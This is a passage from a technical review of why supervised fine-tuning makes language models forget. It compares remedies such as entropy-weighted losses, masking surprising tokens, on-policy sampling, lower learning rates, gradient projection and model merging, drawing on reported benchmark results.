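EAFT reduced forgetting in all five comparisons by Diao and colleagues, even though it shifts training towards uncertain tokens and does nothing to protect the other valid continuations there. If training on one of several valid continuations were the main cause of forgetting, EAFT should have made it worse. The result suggests that, in models that have already had instruction tuning, a larger cause is training on tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions.

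The LP-SFT results suggest instead that losing the alternatives is the larger cause in the Qwen3 base models. LP-SFT trains on confident conflicts at full strength, yet it prevented most of the loss in Qwen3-14B, and most of its benefit on Qwen3-4B came from positions with several candidates.

Both could be right, because the causes may differ between base models and instruction-tuned ones. It is also possible that both methods work mainly by keeping a model closer to where it started. The success of LP-SFT's simpler versions supports this. But when Diao and colleagues added an ordinary KL penalty to standard SFT, the penalty reduced forgetting only in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. General scores for the other two models on mathematics were slightly lower than with standard SFT. Staying close to the original model therefore isn't always enough, at least with the one penalty strength they used.

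Masking uncertain tokens, the opposite of EAFT's approach, can also beat standard SFT. Liu, Sun and colleagues trained models on 3,000 mathematics problems with this masking plus added penalties. The average pass@1 on four competitions was 41.7 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 41.0 for standard SFT, and 43.1 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 39.1. With the masking alone, the smaller model scored 39.4, worse than standard SFT, and the larger one scored 41.3, better than standard SFT. These scores measure the skill being trained rather than forgetting, but they are another reason not to infer the cause of the harm from the success of one loss.

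Neither paper includes a direct comparison that combines the two methods. Researchers could train the same model with cross-entropy or EAFT's weights, each with and without LP-SFT's penalty, and repeat this for a base model and its instruction-tuned version. If the combination prevented clearly more forgetting than either method alone, both causes would probably contribute to the forgetting.

### Less forgetting is not the same as better predictions

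None of these papers reports HE-PPL, HE-SNR or accuracy on a fixed set of uncertain tokens in held-out text. The omission is most surprising for LP-SFT, whose first author introduced HE-SNR. At best, the results show less forgetting, but they don't show that any loss repairs the effect that Wang, Fu and colleagues reported.

There is some reason to doubt that EAFT would prevent it. Diao and colleagues found that EAFT lowered the loss on high-entropy training tokens about as quickly as standard SFT. If standard SFT does this by memorising the training text, and makes predictions at similar positions in new text worse, EAFT probably does the same. DFT could well be worse than standard SFT at predicting such tokens in new text, because it narrows the model's choices further.

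The effect of LP-SFT is harder to predict. In text written by the base model, it kept nearly all the plausible alternatives above a probability of 0.001. But an alternative can fall from 0.25 to 0.01 and still pass that test, even though its loss rises by 3.2. Self-distillation counteracts overconfidence most directly, and its turning point falls almost exactly where the High-Entropy Decision Set begins. But the average entropy that Wang, Gu and colleagues report shows only that the model spread its probability more widely, not whether it gave more to the tokens that actually came next.

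## Can different data, update limits or model merging prevent it?

Developers can also keep the cross-entropy loss and change the training text, limit the updates, or average several trained models. Some of these remedies greatly reduce forgetting, and lowering the learning rate alone can remove nearly all of it. None of the studies scored a fixed set of uncertain tokens before and after SFT, but a few measured related things, such as variety and calibration.

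### Text with fewer surprising tokens

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* that a model forgets less when it trains on answers it wrote itself. They sampled many answers to each training problem, kept the correct ones and trained on them instead of the dataset's reference answers. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average perplexity of 4.83 on the reference answers and 1.16 on its own.

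They suspected that the benefit came from fewer surprising tokens, so they tried removing such tokens from the reference answers. Before training, the model scores every target token, and those with a perplexity above 2.5 don't count towards the loss. A single token's perplexity is 1/p(target), so this masks the tokens that the model gives a probability below 0.4, which make up about 20–24% of the total.

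The table shows percentage changes from the original models' scores after training on MBPP. The other tasks include mathematics, science questions and database queries.

| Training text | Gemma 2 2B: MBPP | Gemma 2 2B: other tasks | Llama 3 8B: MBPP | Llama 3 8B: other tasks | Preparation (GPU time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | −21.8 | −38.2 | −2.2 | −34.7 | None |
| The model's own correct answers | +5.7 | −8.1 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 12–17 hours |
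| Reference answers, masked | 0.0 | +0.4 | +3.2 | −0.2 | About 5 minutes |

Masking prevented the forgetting, but Gemma learned nothing. Standard SFT made both models worse even at the task they were trained on, which suggests the settings were poorly chosen. When Wu and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ without masking, Gemma's decline on other tasks shrank from 38.2% to 4.7%, and Llama's from 34.7% to 1.6%.

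Masking a random quarter of the tokens also reduced Gemma's loss on other tasks, to 8.6%, and masking the least surprising quarter reduced it to 7.9%. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which tokens were masked.

However, masking only the most surprising targets, those with a probability below 0.001 (about 6% of tokens), reduced the loss to 2.9%. Few of those targets would be among the model's ten most likely tokens, so few would belong to the High-Entropy Decision Set. Gemma therefore still trained on nearly all the tokens in that set, yet it forgot little.

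### What the mask does at uncertain tokens

Masking surprising tokens isn't the same as masking uncertain ones. The mask removes a target when the model confidently predicts a different token, even though entropy is low there. It keeps a target with a probability of 0.6, even if nine other tokens share the rest and entropy is 1.55 nats. The two are easy to confuse, and *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method once as masking tokens with high entropy and once as masking those with high loss.

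Masking by surprise can also make a model overconfident. Suppose the model gives `grep` 0.45, `find` 0.25, `ls` 0.20 and `cat` 0.10, and the training text contains the four commands in those proportions. Standard SFT would leave the model as it is, because the updates from different examples cancel on average. The mask removes every example where the target is `find`, `ls` or `cat`, which are the only examples that lower `grep`. Training then keeps raising `grep`, although its probability was already right. A mask based on entropy would skip the position whichever command came next, so it wouldn't favour `grep`.

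Wu and colleagues found that a model trained with masking can keep its scores on other tasks and still lose much of the variety in its answers. They trained Llama on MBPP at the lowest learning rate and had it answer 100 mathematics questions four times each. Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording between answers, rose from 20.5 before training to 40.3 after standard SFT and 40.8 with the mask.

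The mask works badly when the surprising tokens are what the model needs to learn. Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5% with standard SFT, but only to 53.8% with masking. However, masking protected the model's general ability, which rose by 0.6 points on average, whereas standard SFT lowered it by 9.6.

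A later method, *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026), tries to keep the surprising tokens that are useful for training. It scores each token on whether training on it should reduce the loss on held-out examples of the new task, and on whether it would pull important weights back towards their original values, then masks the tokens with the lowest combined scores. This requires held-out examples and extra computation at every step.

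### Training on the model's own samples

Text is on-policy when the model being trained wrote it. Reinforcement learning uses fresh on-policy text throughout training, and two studies from 2025 argue that this is why it causes less forgetting than SFT.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting depends on how far a model's outputs on the new task move from the base model's, measured by KL divergence. In a toy experiment, a small network learned to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in language models. The researchers then worked out which correct labels would move the network least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the difference in forgetting came from what the network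 learned to output rather than the algorithm.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's commands. Suppose the base model gives `grep`, `find`, `ls` and `cat` a probability of 0.25 each, and all but `cat` lead to a working patch. The closest distribution to the base model that always works gives a third to each of the other three, with a divergence of ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats. Copying an agent that always types `grep` also works every time, but the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and the model loses two good options. In theory, training on the model's own successful samples should therefore protect valid alternatives at uncertain tokens. The study measured divergence over the new task as a whole, so it doesn't test this.

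Sampling from the model once, before training, may not be enough to prevent forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, and its scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. The scores fell by 28.9 points when the answers came from a much larger model. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the training data reduced forgetting to little or nothing in the Qwen models tested.

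The result for a single round of sampling conflicts with Wu and colleagues' finding. One possible reason is that Llama-3.2-1B was trained at five times the learning rate of Wu and colleagues' main runs. Chen and colleagues also found a weaker correlation between KL divergence and forgetting, at 0.52. Llama-3.2-1B moved further from its starting point when trained on the larger model's answers than when trained on its own, yet it forgot less.

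Either way, the developer has to pay to generate the answers and needs a way to check them. A coding agent's patches are easier to check than an assistant's open-ended advice, because the developer can run tests on the patches.

### Smaller learning rates

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that SFT needn't cause much forgetting. They found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general ability while the model learned its new subject about as well.

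Joshi, Srebro and Malach's *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) uses this idea to challenge the case for on-policy training. It repeats experiments from the on-policy literature with different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples behind each update). When Qwen2.5-7B learned to use tools, lowering both settings reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on other tasks. The tool test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. In Chen and colleagues' MMLU experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, SFT with retuned settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

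Developers who choose settings only by the new task's score can easily miss this forgetting. On chemistry questions, settings chosen that way scored 2.2 points higher than settings chosen for both learning and retention, but lost 7.1 more points on other tasks. Joshi and colleagues could not tell from the training loss or the size of the weight changes which runs would cause severe forgetting, so they had to test other abilities directly. Their full search covered 21 combinations of settings, although a shortcut using four found equally good ones on two of three tasks.

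The exception was the US bar exam. SFT's best trade-off between gain and loss there was a gain of 23.3 points and a loss of 9.9 elsewhere. Limiting the loss to 3 points cut the gain to 7.3. Self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model sees the example answer and guides the model's own attempts, gained 18.5 points within the same limit.

Unfamiliar facts are another hard case. Prashant and colleagues compared a small fixed learning rate with FINCH, their own schedule, which divides the learning rate by the square root of the recent training loss. A batch with a loss of 4 therefore gets half the learning rate of one with a loss of 1. The changes on general tests are averages in points:

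| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Standard SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

FINCH also preserved calibration better than standard SFT, which matters because overconfidence is one way predictions at uncertain tokens get worse. But the researchers chose each competing method's checkpoint by its score on the new task, the rule that Joshi and colleagues warn against, so the table may exaggerate how much forgetting is unavoidable with standard SFT.

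In Joshi and colleagues' learning-rate experiments, the runs with little forgetting used the same examples as the runs with severe forgetting, including any confident conflicts and any positions with several valid continuations. Such tokens alone therefore aren't enough to cause severe forgetting. The worse scores that Wang, Fu and colleagues found at uncertain tokens could likewise depend heavily on the settings of their one SFT recipe.

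### Restricting the direction of the update

A lower learning rate shrinks every change to the weights. Sun and colleagues instead remove the part of each safety update that is likely to affect general ability. At regular intervals they compute gradients on small sets of general data, covering abilities such as reasoning and coding. They then replace each safety gradient g with

g′ = g − B(Bᵀg)

where the columns of B are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the general gradients. In a model with two weights, suppose the general gradient points along the first weight and the safety gradient is (3, 4). The projected gradient is (0, 4), so a small step leaves the loss on the general data almost unchanged.

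The researchers tested this with SFT followed by preference training. The average gain over the original model rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages combine safety with general ability, so they don't show how much of the alignment tax the method removed.

The method needs suitable general data and extra gradient computations, and it preserves only what the loss on that data measures. The average loss can stay the same while predictions at uncertain tokens get worse. Researchers could address this by computing the gradients on general data only at tokens where the base model is uncertain. The method would then be one of the few remedies that directly target the reported effect.

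*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) needs no general data. A weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input more than others, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, ranks them. The method adds a penalty for changing how each matrix acts on its strongest directions, 768 of them by default:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix and W the current one, V and U hold the strongest input and output directions, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The sum runs over the protected matrices. After training on mathematics, the average scores were:

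| Model | Mathematics: before | Mathematics: SFT | Mathematics: with penalty | Other tests: before | Other tests: SFT | Other tests: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |

The penalty halved Qwen's small loss on other tests, while Llama had no loss to prevent. Llama's pass@k on mathematics was 49.2 with the penalty and 46.3 with standard SFT. This gap was larger than the one in its average score, so the penalty may have preserved some alternative ways of reaching a solution. Qwen's pass@k barely differed. Training with the penalty used 6% more GPU-hours and about 60% more peak memory.

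### Merging separately trained models

Fu and colleagues proposed merging in 2024 as a cure for the dataset biases they blamed for the alignment tax. Their method, Disperse-Then-Merge, has three steps:

1. Split the instruction data at random into four parts.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each part.
3. Average the four models' weights.

The idea is that the copies learn the same general skills but different biases, so averaging weakens the biases. Suppose each copy favours a different one of the four commands, giving it a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. If averaging the weights has roughly the same effect as averaging the models' scores, the merged model gives each command 0.25 again. A bias found throughout the dataset would remain, because a random split puts it in all four parts.

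On Llama-2-7B, the merged model averaged 34.5 over nine benchmarks, compared with 32.9 for standard SFT and 30.1 for the base model. It beat standard SFT on all nine, though by only one problem on HumanEval, a coding test. A model trained with pretraining-style text mixed in averaged 32.7. A merge of models trained on all the data with different settings averaged 32.6, so merging alone doesn't explain the gain.

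Training on less data might by itself prevent the drop in benchmark scores. Fu and colleagues had seen MMLU and BBH scores rise and then fall as they added data, and they trained each of the four copies they merged on only a quarter of it. Comparing the merged model with a single model trained on one quarter would help separate the effect of merging from the effect of using less data. The method adds little computation, since the four copies together process the same amount of text as one standard run, and the merged model is no slower to use. The benchmarks don't measure whether merging restored probability to valid alternatives.

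WiSE-FT, a simpler kind of merging, did badly in Prashant and colleagues' experiment with invented authors. It averages the fine-tuned model with the original, which should restore some of the original's abilities. Qwen3-4B learned the new facts almost as well with WiSE-FT as with standard SFT, but it lost 15.7 points on general tests, compared with 9.6 under standard SFT. Llama-3-8B lost 20.2 points, compared with 9.0. The researchers chose these versions, too, by their scores on the new facts, which favours mixtures containing little of the original model.
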